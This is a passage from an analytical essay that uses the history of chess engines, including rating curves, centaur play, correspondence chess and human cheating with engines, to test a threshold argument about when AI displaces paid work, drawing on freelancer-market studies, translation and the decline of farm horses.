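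The date at which a computer overtakes even a single player also depends on the conditions of the contest, such as the speed of play. In 1994, a program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of an official tournament of rapid games, three years before a computer beat him in a match at the slower, standard speed.

### When could a grandmaster still expect to win?

Jones gives 2000 as the date when a grandmaster would score 90% against a computer, which is about ten years too late for an ordinary grandmaster. SSDF's top program ended 2000 with a rating of 2607, which gives it an expected score of 65% against a grandmaster rated 2500. A human would have needed a rating of 2989 to score 90% against it, which nobody has ever come close to. At a tournament in Dortmund that summer, the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against some of the world's best players. Even in 1995, grandmasters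 took only 65% of the points against computers in the Harvard Cup.

On SSDF's scale, a 2500-rated grandmaster could still expect to score about 90% against the top program until 1990 or 1991. That expected score fell to about 10% in 2006, when the top program reached 2902. The drop from 90% to 10% took about sixteen years, close to the fifteen that the formula gives for an engine gaining 50 points a year.

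Jones's figures fit much better if the human is the world's strongest player. Against Kasparov's record rating of 2851, the top program had an expected score of about 10% at the end of 1998 and about 90% at the end of 2008. That crossing took ten years, as Jones said, and began two years before his date. It was faster because the top program gained 778 points in that decade, 303 of them in the 2008 jump. Without the club's new computers, the crossing would have looked slower, even with the same software and the same rating for Kasparov.

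These dates depend on SSDF's scale, which nobody had checked against human games since 2000. Match results from 2003 offer some support for the scale. It put the best program 60 points below Kasparov's record rating that year, and he drew both of his matches against programs. But the matches had stopped by 2008, so the date when the champion's expected score fell to 10% comes from ratings alone.

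### The slow reading of the same history

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, drew nearly the opposite lesson from chess in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating increasingly good players before they passed Kasparov, and that backgammon programs had needed about two decades. She was replying to the argument that AI would take hardly any time to go from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's, since human brains differ so little in size. She knew of few cases where AI went from below human level to above it within years, and these were mostly easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

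AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program of about beginner strength was rated 800, to 2006, when Rybka's SSDF rating passed Kasparov's record. Over those 49 years, ratings rose by an average of 43 points a year, close to Jones's figure of 50. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but tournament results make a long climb plausible. In 1967 a program beat a tournament player rated 1510, roughly the American average. In 1976 another won a tournament section for players rated between 1600 and 1799. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

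Jones and Grace can both be right, because Jones describes one opponent and Grace describes the whole range of players. Take an engine that starts at 800 and gains 50 points a year, and five people rated 800, 1300, 1800, 2300 and 2800. The Elo formula gives these expected scores:

| Year | Engine's rating | Against the 2800 player | Average against all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 800 | 0% | 11% |
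| 10 | 1300 | 0% | 30% |
| 20 | 1800 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 30 | 2300 | 5% | 70% |
| 40 | 2800 | 50% | 89% |
| 50 | 3300 | 95% | 99% |

The engine's score against the strongest player seems to stay flat for thirty years, then rises from 5% to 95% in twenty. Its average score against the group rises by about 20 percentage points every decade for forty years. The engine overtakes each of the five players at a different time, so the average is close to a straight line. An occupation would resemble the champion's column if only the best work had any value, and the group's column if employers paid for work at every level.

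Grace drew a similar conclusion about AI in general. If a system combines many skills, and each passes through the human range gradually and at its own time, the system's overall performance probably won't change much faster than the separate skills do. This directly challenges the threshold argument's fourth premise, that enough tasks cross the threshold at around the same time.

Grace also gave reasons why chess might be a misleading guide. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled, whereas she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Going from beginner to world champion takes about 35 doublings at 60 points each, but seven at 300. An AI that improved with hardware as brains seem to improve with size could therefore cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. Grace acknowledges that her estimate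 rests on a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence and on an unsupported guess about chess.

Her critics soon had a better example in Go. Her article described Go programs as nearly superhuman and showed them improving gradually. Fourteen months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

A reader of Grace's article objected that human chess skill may vary so widely because the best players have trained for much longer than everyone else. If people differ less in general intelligence than in chess, a general AI could cross the human range more quickly. This is a fair objection to Grace's comparison with Einstein, but it matters less for the threshold argument, which compares AI with skilled professionals, who also have years of training.

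### How far ahead engines are now

SSDF published no ratings after 2023, but other testers have continued. In November 2026, Pohl (2026), who runs an engine-testing site, rated the latest release of the free engine Stockfish at 3905, which is 1,023 points above Carlsen's record. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score about 3 points in 1,000 games against it. With SSDF's last rating of 3586 instead, the formula gives him about 17.

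Neither prediction deserves much trust. Pohl writes that engine ratings have had no realistic human scale since engines became superhuman, and he calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion. Ratings for the same engine also vary a great deal between lists. Pohl rates the previous release, Stockfish 18, at 3875, while CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, rates it at 4103 on a list for fast games of a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), the journalist Frederic Friedel predicted that no engine will ever pass 4000, for a reason that "lies in the game", although one already had on CCRL's list.

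Friedel may still be right that a ceiling exists, since nobody can beat a player who never makes a losing mistake. Pohl starts his test games from openings chosen to make draws less likely, yet in 39,000 of them, 63% were draws and Black won only 41 games. Stockfish has nevertheless gained 94 points on Pohl's rating scale since June 2023, about 30 a year. A human opponent would hardly notice this improvement, which by the rating formula cuts Carlsen's expected score from about 5 points in 1,000 games to about 3.

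Games at odds, in which the engine starts with a handicap, show the gap more concretely. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, and gave him a different advantage each time, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Since then, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained for odds games has beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight, a handicap that would normally let a competent club player beat a much stronger one.

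## What changed in chess after engines passed the best players

People spent over $100 million on chess computers in 1982, when a good club player could still beat any of them, and professional players still make a living two decades after engines overtook the world champion. Engines did not go from nearly worthless to very valuable in the late 1990s, as they would have if the economics of chess had followed the results.

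### The market for weak engines

Fidelity Electronics began selling the first home chess computer, the Chess Challenger, in 1977. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) puts worldwide sales at about 300,000 machines in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. The industry's yearly revenue first passed $100 million in 1982, or more than $300 million in today's money.

Customers returned the earliest chess computers because the machines took too long, made illegal moves or didn't work at all, according to a trade article from about 1984 that Perkins (2001) reposted as *Pity the Poor Chess Computer Buyer*. Sales grew sharply with a later model, the Chess Challenger 7, which more than a quarter of a million people bought. It cost under $120 and played at a rating of about 1150. In Sports Illustrated's *The Name of the Game for Christmas Giving This Year* (1979), a 16-year-old computer chess expert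 called it "a solid sparring partner" and the best buy for most players. The same guide listed a stronger machine at $375, which the trade article rates at about 1500. By the Elo formula, that machine should have taken 88% of the points from the Chess Challenger 7.

Some of these buyers may have wanted a gadget more than an opponent. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards* attributes the original Chess Challenger's success to novelty, since the machine played below amateur level. But novelty can't explain why demand lasted. In 1987, ten years after the first machine, over a million people in West Germany had access to a chess computer and 1.8 million planned to buy one, according to Gaessler and Piezunka.

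Revenue then fell as the machines improved. By 1989 the world market for chess computers was worth about $45 million a year, less than half the 1982 figure, although the top program on the SSDF list had gained about 400 points in the previous five years. Spacious Mind's *Fidelity Welcome Message*, a page on a collector's site, attributes the fall to home computers, which could run equally strong chess software at a fraction of the price. Fidelity made huge losses. By 1995 only one dedicated machine was still competing in the microcomputer world championship, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Dedicated Chess Computers*. The revenue figures leave out software, so total spending on computer chess may have held up better. Still, the revenue of the companies that made chess computers was a misleading measure of how strong engines were.

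### Who learned from the machines

Gaessler and Piezunka tested whether chess computers improved human play. They compared tournament players in Western Europe, who could buy the machines from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who could hardly get one before 1989 because of a Western embargo on electronics. The two groups' ratings had followed similar trends before 1977. Access to chess computers then gave the Western players an average advantage of about 11 Elo points, which disappeared after the Soviet market opened.

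A gain of eleven points is small, raising a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. But it is an average over everyone in the region, whether or not they owned a machine, so the people who trained with one probably gained more.

Chess computers helped only players weaker than the best machine on sale. A computer rated 2000 could help a player rated 1900, but a player rated 2300 had to wait for a better model. This is good evidence for the threshold argument's third premise, that a system's value depends on how well it performs against a human standard. However, each player's threshold was different. Club players benefited first and professionals much later, so chess as a whole never changed suddenly.

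Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways during the 1980s, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for signs that the machines themselves were responsible. Early chess computers always opened the same way as White, which made them dull opponents for anyone practising as Black. Western players' moves did improve more in their games as White, though the difference between the colours was not statistically significant. Players in countries with few chess events gained more than others. Players with access to the machines also entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they were practising against computers instead of people. But they were worse at punishing an opponent's blunders, perhaps because computers don't make mistakes from lost concentration.

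### Preparation at the top

Engines changed professional chess before they could beat the best players. Until the 1990s, players often adjourned a long game after several hours and resumed it another day, and their assistants analysed the position overnight. Once computers could do much of this work, organisers started making players finish in one sitting. The 1995 match between Kasparov and Viswanathan Anand was the first world title match without adjournments, and the 1996 match between Anatoly Karpov and Gata Kamsky was the last with them. Both took place before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. An engine much weaker than Karpov could still help him by finding a tactic that his tired assistants had missed.

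The way players prepare for games also changed. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has said that young players now have access to things he lacked while growing up in Russia, including strong computer opponents that are always available, huge collections of games, and perfect play in some endgames.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, measured how much these changes improved elite play. For every year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used the engine Stockfish to check the moves in these players' slow tournament games, leaving out the first ten moves, which players at this level know by heart, and everything after move 60. That left 11.6 million moves, about half of them by opponents. They mainly measured how far each move fell short of Stockfish's choice and how often players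 chose the same move as Stockfish.

The best players' accuracy was roughly level until the mid to late 1990s, rose gradually until the early 2010s and then flattened out. The juniors, by contrast, improved suddenly in about 1999. They were some 200 rating points weaker than the top 20, so engines would have become useful to them earlier, as Gaessler and Piezunka's finding predicts. But the internet arrived in the same years and gave young players access to millions of games. Bilalić and colleagues admit that their evidence about engines is largely circumstantial.

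Between 1995 and 2010, the top 20 players' rate of agreement with Stockfish rose by only about 2 percentage points. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than 8 points, but it covered only world champions and their opponents. Even the 2-point rise may overstate how much better people became at finding moves themselves, since modern players often memorise engine-checked openings well beyond move ten.

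In the late 2010s, a new kind of chess engine appeared that used neural networks trained by playing millions of games against themselves. Bilalić and colleagues found no visible effect on the top players. The older engines were already far better than any human, so players may have had little more to learn from stronger ones.

Go players responded much faster than chess players. The best Go program before this new generation was rated about 2000, when the top human was close to 4000. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, went above 5000. Bilalić and colleagues cite research showing that the quality of professional moves was stable until early 2017, when a free engine of the new type came out. Quality then rose by half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Players doing military service in South Korea, who couldn't use the engine, showed no significant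 improvement. Go is a harder game, so its players may have had more to learn. But the comparison fits the view that engines affect human play quickly when they overtake the best players quickly, and that chess changed slowly because its engines had approached the top slowly.

### Cheating

A player gains from cheating only if the engine is stronger than he is and he can consult it unnoticed. Weak players could therefore benefit from early engines. At the 1993 World Open in Philadelphia, an unknown player calling himself John von Neumann wore headphones and drew with a grandmaster. Cheating became practical for professionals once engines were small, cheap and better than grandmasters. In 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

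In 2012 FIDE suspended a French grandmaster, his coach and a third player for cheating at the 2010 Olympiad, the main team championship. It found that the third player had checked moves with an engine at home in France and sent them to the coach, who signalled each move by where he stood in the hall. Organisers now ban phones, scan players and often delay the broadcast of moves.

Statistical tests for cheating compare a player's moves with an engine's. Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimates how often someone of a given rating should agree with the engine and looks for players who agree too often. The test works best on people who copy many moves, but a grandmaster might need help only once or twice in a game. When Carlsen accused Hans Niemann of cheating in 2022, Regan found no evidence of it in Niemann's recent games over the board. Niemann had admitted cheating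 online when he was younger, but denied ever doing so in person. Superhuman engines have harmed chess by creating this suspicion, and prize lists don't show that harm.

### What a person could add to an engine

A centaur is a human and an engine playing together as one side. Kasparov promoted the idea. In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament with $20,000 in prizes, where players could use any help they liked. Partway through the tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was "a GM armed with a computer".

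Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three ordinary computers. Cramton had an American rating of 1685 and Stephen one of 1398. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2½–1½ against a Russian grandmaster, who had his own computers and a partner rated above 2600. They also outlasted Hydra, the engine that beat Michael Adams later that month.

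The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three promising moves, split the analysis and compared different engines' evaluations. They knew which types of position each engine evaluated poorly. They also tried to spot what engines missed because they searched only a limited number of moves ahead, a problem called the horizon effect. Before the final, Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of online games. In the decisive game, they played an attacking move he had found in a correspondence game, and later rejected the move that nearly every engine preferred.

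People didn't need to be strong players in the usual sense to work well with engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine tournaments, and concluded that AI had made their traditional chess skills obsolete. People were still useful during this period, but the most useful ones were no longer the same people as before.

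The human advantage soon came into doubt. In June 2007, an engine running without human help on 32 processors won the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle tournament, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. Five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone, and no grandmaster qualified. But the winner had far more computing power than most of its rivals, so its victory doesn't prove that human help would have made it weaker.

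Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 freestyle performances with about 850 by engines alone, from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with a later version of Stockfish, but engines alone made slightly smaller mistakes on average. The comparison can't settle whether human help made engines play better, because many of the freestyle entries were engines playing alone. In the 2007 qualifier, about half the participants let their engines play automatically.

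People often say that centaurs, teams of humans and engines, kept their advantage over engines alone until about 2014. Anson Williams and his helpers won a 30-player event that year (Nickel, 2014, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). Wins had become scarce by 2017, when a participant in another contest with $20,000 in prizes put its draw rate at 89% (Ozymandias, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*).

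People disagree about when humans stopped helping engines partly because they define that point differently. In a centaur team, where a human plays with an engine's help, the human can always play the engine's move, so a sensible player need never make the team worse. The human improves the team only by correctly overruling the engine. Chances to do that take longer to find as engines get better, so humans probably stopped helping in one-hour games years before they stopped helping in slower ones. Nickel reported in 2007 that many freestyle players wanted longer games for this reason.

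### The check from correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, allows them to use engines. If people can still add anything to an engine's play, it should show in correspondence games.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, thinks that until recently human players could find strong moves that engines missed. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a 2017 game in which he beat the Russian champion with an opening move that appeared to lose a piece. Engines underrated the move unless they searched deeply. He says neural-network engines ended such opportunities. In the world final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn to the square he wanted, and the game was still a draw.

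The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Of the remaining 120 games in the final, only one ended in an ordinary win. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) reports that by late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. If the better player won all of the other 2%, he would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating lead of just seven points.

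This dates the end of any useful human advantage to around 2020, about fourteen years after engines passed the best human on the SSDF list. People may still add something, because both sides in a correspondence game have a person and an engine, and the draws show only that one person's contribution is worth hardly more than another's. If chess is a draw with good play, as most experts believe, even an improvement in someone's moves might never win a game. The ICCF is trying to make small advantages count. In November 2025, a tournament on its server began testing a system that splits the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one player has more material at the end of a drawn game.

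### Why professional players kept their jobs

A chess tournament sells a contest between people, so a better engine isn't a substitute for the players. Spectators can watch engines play each other at a higher standard whenever they like, but most prefer to watch humans. The Spectator's columnist found engine-assisted correspondence chess too rarefied to enjoy.

Prize money shows no clear effect from engines in either direction. Kasparov and Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, when engines were no threat to either of them. Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. The fall isn't good evidence that engines reduced prize money, because these sums depend on a few sponsors, and Kasparov and Karpov's rivalry was unusually famous.

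Far more people play chess now than before engines passed the best players. The largest website, Chess.com, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many of those accounts are inactive. Much of the growth came after 2020, with the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so it is unlikely to have been caused by engines passing the best players. Engines probably helped in smaller ways. They let amateurs check their games for mistakes without paying a coach, and they show spectators who is winning in positions that few of them could judge for themselves.

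Engines replaced some of the work people did to support players. Players no longer need assistants to analyse adjourned games overnight, and amateurs rely less on human practice partners. Top players still employ grandmasters to help them prepare, but much of that job is now choosing which positions to give an engine and deciding which of its suggested moves a human could remember and play.

Paid matches against engines were the work that disappeared most abruptly. Kramnik received $500,000 for his 2006 match with Deep Fritz and would have received $1 million if he had won. He lost, and it was the last match of its kind.

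## When being better than an expert changes what work is worth

The threshold argument's third premise is that a system's economic value on a task tracks its performance against a human standard. Chess only partly supports this, since many people bought weak engines and superhuman engines never took prize money from human players. Outside chess, whether the premise holds depends largely on whether the task is a contest.

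### Contests and ordinary production

Some paid work resembles a contest, where pay depends on doing better than somebody else and a small difference in skill can decide who gets everything. A trading program that detects a mispriced share a moment after its rivals earns nothing from it, but a slightly faster version might take most such trades. Lawsuits, bids for a single contract and attempts to break into a computer network also have winners and losers. In work like this, an AI system may be worth little until it nearly matches the best opponent, and worth a great deal soon after.

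Unlike chess, most work produces something people can use. The essay *How To Become A Centaur* calls most of the world the opposite of a chess game, because in most of the world both players can win. A translation half as good as a professional's may still be worth having if it is cheap enough. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Most of those users would presumably never have hired a translator to read a menu or a hotel review.

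Each use of translation has its own minimum quality, so as machine translation improves, it becomes good enough for one use after another. Its total value can then rise smoothly, much as a chess engine's average score against players of very different strengths rises smoothly as the engine improves.

### The cost rule

Economists usually assume that machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people at a quality buyers will accept. Under this assumption, a machine can take over a task while it is still much worse than a professional.

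An AI can be worse than an expert and still be worth using, but how much worse depends on how easily the buyer can recognise a failure. Suppose a person charges 100 to recover a lost password, and an AI attempt costs 1. The buyer can check each password for free by trying it on the file, and can keep buying attempts until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a success costs 1/*p* on average. The AI is therefore cheaper if *p* is above 1%, even though no employer would accept a success rate that low from a person.

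*Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, estimates how large the cost gap can be (Stevens, 2026). It follows firms that hired people through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. More than half of the firms that used these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on them most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the next most reliant group, the figure was 30 cents.

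These ratios probably overstate the savings. Stevens could not see what firms spent on staff and equipment to run the AI, or whether its work was as good. The heaviest users had also spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so some of the fall in their spending might have happened anyway. But even at 30 cents on the dollar, a firm could accept noticeably worse work and still be better off.

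### An example with checking

Buyers often can't recognise a failure for free. The following illustration uses invented figures to show what difference that makes. A person does a job for 100 and never gets it wrong. An AI attempt costs 1. Checking the attempt costs 30 and catches every failure, after which the person does the job from scratch. An error that nobody catches costs 500. If the AI's success rate is *p*, the average cost of each method is:

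- person alone: 100
- AI with checking: 1 + 30 + 100(1 − p) = 131 − 100p
- AI without checking: 1 + 500(1 − p) = 501 − 500p

| AI's success rate | Cheapest method | Total cost | Human labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Person alone | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | AI with checking | 81 | 80 |
| 70% | AI with checking | 61 | 60 |
| 90% | AI with checking | 41 | 40 |
| 92.5% | AI with checking | 38.5 | 37.5 |
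| 92.5% | AI without checking | 38.5 | 0 |
| 95% | AI without checking | 26 | 0 |
| 99% | AI without checking | 6 | 0 |

Using the AI saves money once its success rate passes 31%, and the savings grow by 1 for each further percentage point. Above 92.5%, it is cheaper not to check the AI's work. Spending on human labour then falls from 37.5 to zero, but total cost doesn't jump because the employer now bears an average of 37.5 in uncaught errors, which is 7.5% of 500.

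Employment can therefore change abruptly even where productivity does not. Productivity here means output for a given total cost, because output per hour of human labour would jump as the hours disappear. An accountant tracking the total cost of each job would see nothing unusual on the day the checker lost her work. The accountant would notice the change only afterwards, when costs began to fall five times as fast with each further point of success.

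The two thresholds could be close together in time. Going from a 31% success rate to 92.5% takes about 575 points under the Elo formula. An AI that gained 240 points a year against a fixed task, roughly the rate that Barak's and Hilton's assumptions imply for software, would need about 2.4 years. An engine gaining 50 points a year would need more than eleven years.

Both thresholds can be below expert level. Suppose the person also makes an uncaught error in one job out of twenty. The AI then becomes worth using when it succeeds about 25% of the time. Because the AI is cheap, the employer drops the human altogether when it reaches 92%, even though the person succeeds 95% of the time.

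The second threshold depends heavily on the cost of an uncaught error. In the original example, the employer stops checking when the AI's failure rate drops below 30/(500 − 100), or 7.5%, which is the cost of checking divided by the extra cost of leaving a failure uncaught. If an uncaught error costs only 200, the employer stops checking when the failure rate drops below 30%. If it costs 5,000, the rate must drop below about 0.6%. A firm might stop having people check its product descriptions years before it stops having them check its contracts, even if it uses the same AI for both.

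When checking is expensive, employers adopt the AI later but more abruptly. If checking a job costs as much as doing it, the AI is useless to the employer until its success rate reaches about 80%. At that point, using the AI's work unchecked becomes cheaper than hiring a person, and the AI replaces all 100 units of human labour at once. The threshold argument predicts this pattern, which comes from the difficulty of checking.

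Careless checking makes the middle period start later and end sooner. If the checker misses one failure in five, the AI becomes worth using at about 62% instead of 31%, and the check stops being worthwhile at about 91%. Colliander reports that experts warn missed errors are a growing risk in translation, because the more natural a machine's text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter.

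### A model in which AI first helps workers

The example follows a single job, but clients may order more jobs if each one is cheaper. At a 50% success rate, each job needs 80 units of human labour instead of 100, so people would have as much work as before if clients ordered 25% more jobs. At 90%, clients would have to order two and a half times as many as before.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, turned this race between cheaper work and lost customers into a model. Several identical freelancers compete to sell the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, which cuts a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But as AI improves, more clients use it themselves, so the top price that anyone will pay a freelancer, *S*(*a*), falls. In the model, each freelancer's volume of work is proportional to

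S(a) − (1 − a)c

A small rise in *a* saves the freelancer money in proportion to *c* but lowers *S*. Qiao and colleagues assume that *S* falls slowly at first and faster later, as clients recommend AI to one another and software companies build tools for particular occupations. At some level of AI, which they call the inflection point, the saving equals the loss. Each improvement in AI increases freelancers' work and profit up to that point and reduces them beyond it.

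On a graph of freelancers' work, though, the inflection point is just the peak of a curve. Suppose *c* is 100 and *S*(*a*) is 200 − 100*a*². The volume of work rises by 25% as AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing half of them, then falls back to its starting level by the time AI can do them all. The curve is almost flat near its peak, so freelancers would hardly notice the moment when AI stopped helping them. The model predicts a reversal, so AI's effects so far could mislead anyone who judges it by them, but it doesn't predict a collapse. The inflection point also depends on how fast clients switch, and nothing in the model ties it to expert performance. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict where it lies for any given occupation.

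### What happened to freelancers

Qiao and colleagues tested the model on a large freelance platform, using data from May to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and January to October 2023, after it did. They matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, pay and ratings, and compared how the groups' work changed. They chose construction designers because ChatGPT could do very little construction design.

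After ChatGPT's release, translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less relative to the designers, while web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Qiao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development.

The earnings figures are less reliable than they look. Freelancers took no new job in about four fifths of the monthly records, and with so many zeros, a logarithmic measure of earnings gives great weight to whether someone found any work. When Qiao and colleagues used a different method to build the comparison group, the translators' loss shrank to about 15% and the web developers' gain to about 23%.

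The comparison group, construction designers, may also be a problem. Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis for eleven more occupations and found gains in nine of them. The largest was in photography, where freelancers took about 24% more jobs, although ChatGPT could not take photographs. It seems more likely that construction designers had a bad year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, which would make other occupations appear to gain. If so, the web developers' 6.4% gain may not be real, and the translators' loss may be larger than estimated.

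Qiao and colleagues used the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second test. They report that four occupations switched from gaining work to losing it: financial planning, information security, contract law and community management. But none of the four declines was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and all four occupations had still gained work over the two releases combined. Under the model, no occupation should switch from losing work to gaining it, and they found none that did. However, only three occupations had lost work after the first release, so only those three could have made that switch. They kept the inflection-point account in the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026).

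In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues studied every job post and bid on a leading freelancing platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They compared types of work that overlap with ChatGPT's abilities to types that don't. In the overlapping types, job posts fell by 22.1%, bids by 16.8% and the total value of completed jobs by 31.5%. Job posts dropped by about 10% as soon as ChatGPT launched and then kept falling, while bids declined only gradually, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job.

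Liu and colleagues found no exception for web development, since demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work. But freelancers' bids for programming jobs held up better, because ChatGPT let people who had done other work move into coding. Those who moved kept their earnings roughly level, while those who stayed in exposed work lost about 21%. Most of the movement came from freelancers with high ratings. A count of the jobs a web developer takes reflects both this kind of movement and the demand for web development, so Liu and colleagues' count of job posts is better evidence of what clients wanted.

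Other studies agree on the direction but not on the size. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work, and image-making jobs fell by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest declines in short jobs. They also found that in fields where AI helps people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of writers on Upwork that found much smaller effects, with 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower earnings.

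Most of these figures describe ChatGPT's first year, when AI was much weaker than it is now. They also cover a small and unusual part of the labour market, where clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. This helps test the third premise, because very little delays a client's decision. In early 2023 ChatGPT was plainly worse than a professional writer or programmer, but clients had already cut their orders by about a fifth.

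Freelancers' incomes may hold up better than one would expect from the demand for each task. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, points out that freelancers spend a lot of time on unpaid tasks, which AI can shorten. Latif's model predicts large changes in how freelancers work but smaller threats to their livelihoods. However, the 52 freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi reported tougher competition.

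### Translators

Translation has the longest record of any profession working alongside improving AI, and the effects began early. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Places where people used it more had lower translator employment. In an article for the foundation Convoco, they estimated the shortfall at about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Google Translate was far below professional standard for most of that time. The shortfall arose even though the translation industry grew over the same period.

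The losses have since grown. The number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost levelled off, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. It has fallen markedly in the last five years, and their share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. These figures exclude freelancers, who have probably done worse. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Machine translation hurt translators slowly while it was poor, and their work declined faster as it approached professional quality. The early losses contradict a strict version of the third premise, but the faster decline later gives it some support.

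Translators' work also resembles the checking example. Many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They run the text through a machine and pay a translator to correct it, which the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its offer from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 for post-editing. That is 30% of the old rate, the same ratio as in the example.

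But checking may not take less effort just because it pays less. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, described thorough post-editing as "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to examine both texts at once. If he is right, agencies are either getting less careful checks or underpaying translators for careful ones. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people take it. By the example's arithmetic, companies have more reason to drop the check when it is worse, and the Financial Times reports that more of them are doing so.

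In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that software developers are going through the same shift as translators, from making things to checking them, and that it will reach salaried staff after freelancers. But according to the Financial Times, AI took over the tedious part of experienced programmers' work and left them to decide what to build, whereas it took over the creative part of translation and left the tedious part.

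All three methods in the example are now in use. In *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (Fan Wenyang 樊文扬, 2026), Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, cites an industry report that machines alone deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks in China, and machines with human post-editing deliver about 40%. People presumably still lead the remaining 30% or so. Peng adds that no reputable publisher prints a machine's translation unchecked, as one would expect where errors have serious consequences. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a similar split, with machines threatening the cheaper end of the market while clients at the top still want skilled translators.

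About 6.9 million people still work in translation in China, and the number is growing by 0.9% a year. The industry's output fell in 2025, though the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. So far, Chinese translators have mostly changed how they work rather than left the profession.

### The horses

Jones said that horses didn't notice engines for more than a century, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The US Census of Agriculture shows a much slower decline. The table gives its counts of horses and mules on farms, in millions, alongside the number of tractors.

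| Year | Horses and mules | Change since previous row | Tractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910 | 24.0 | – | almost none |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 3.4 |
| 1959 | 3.0 | −61% | 4.7 |

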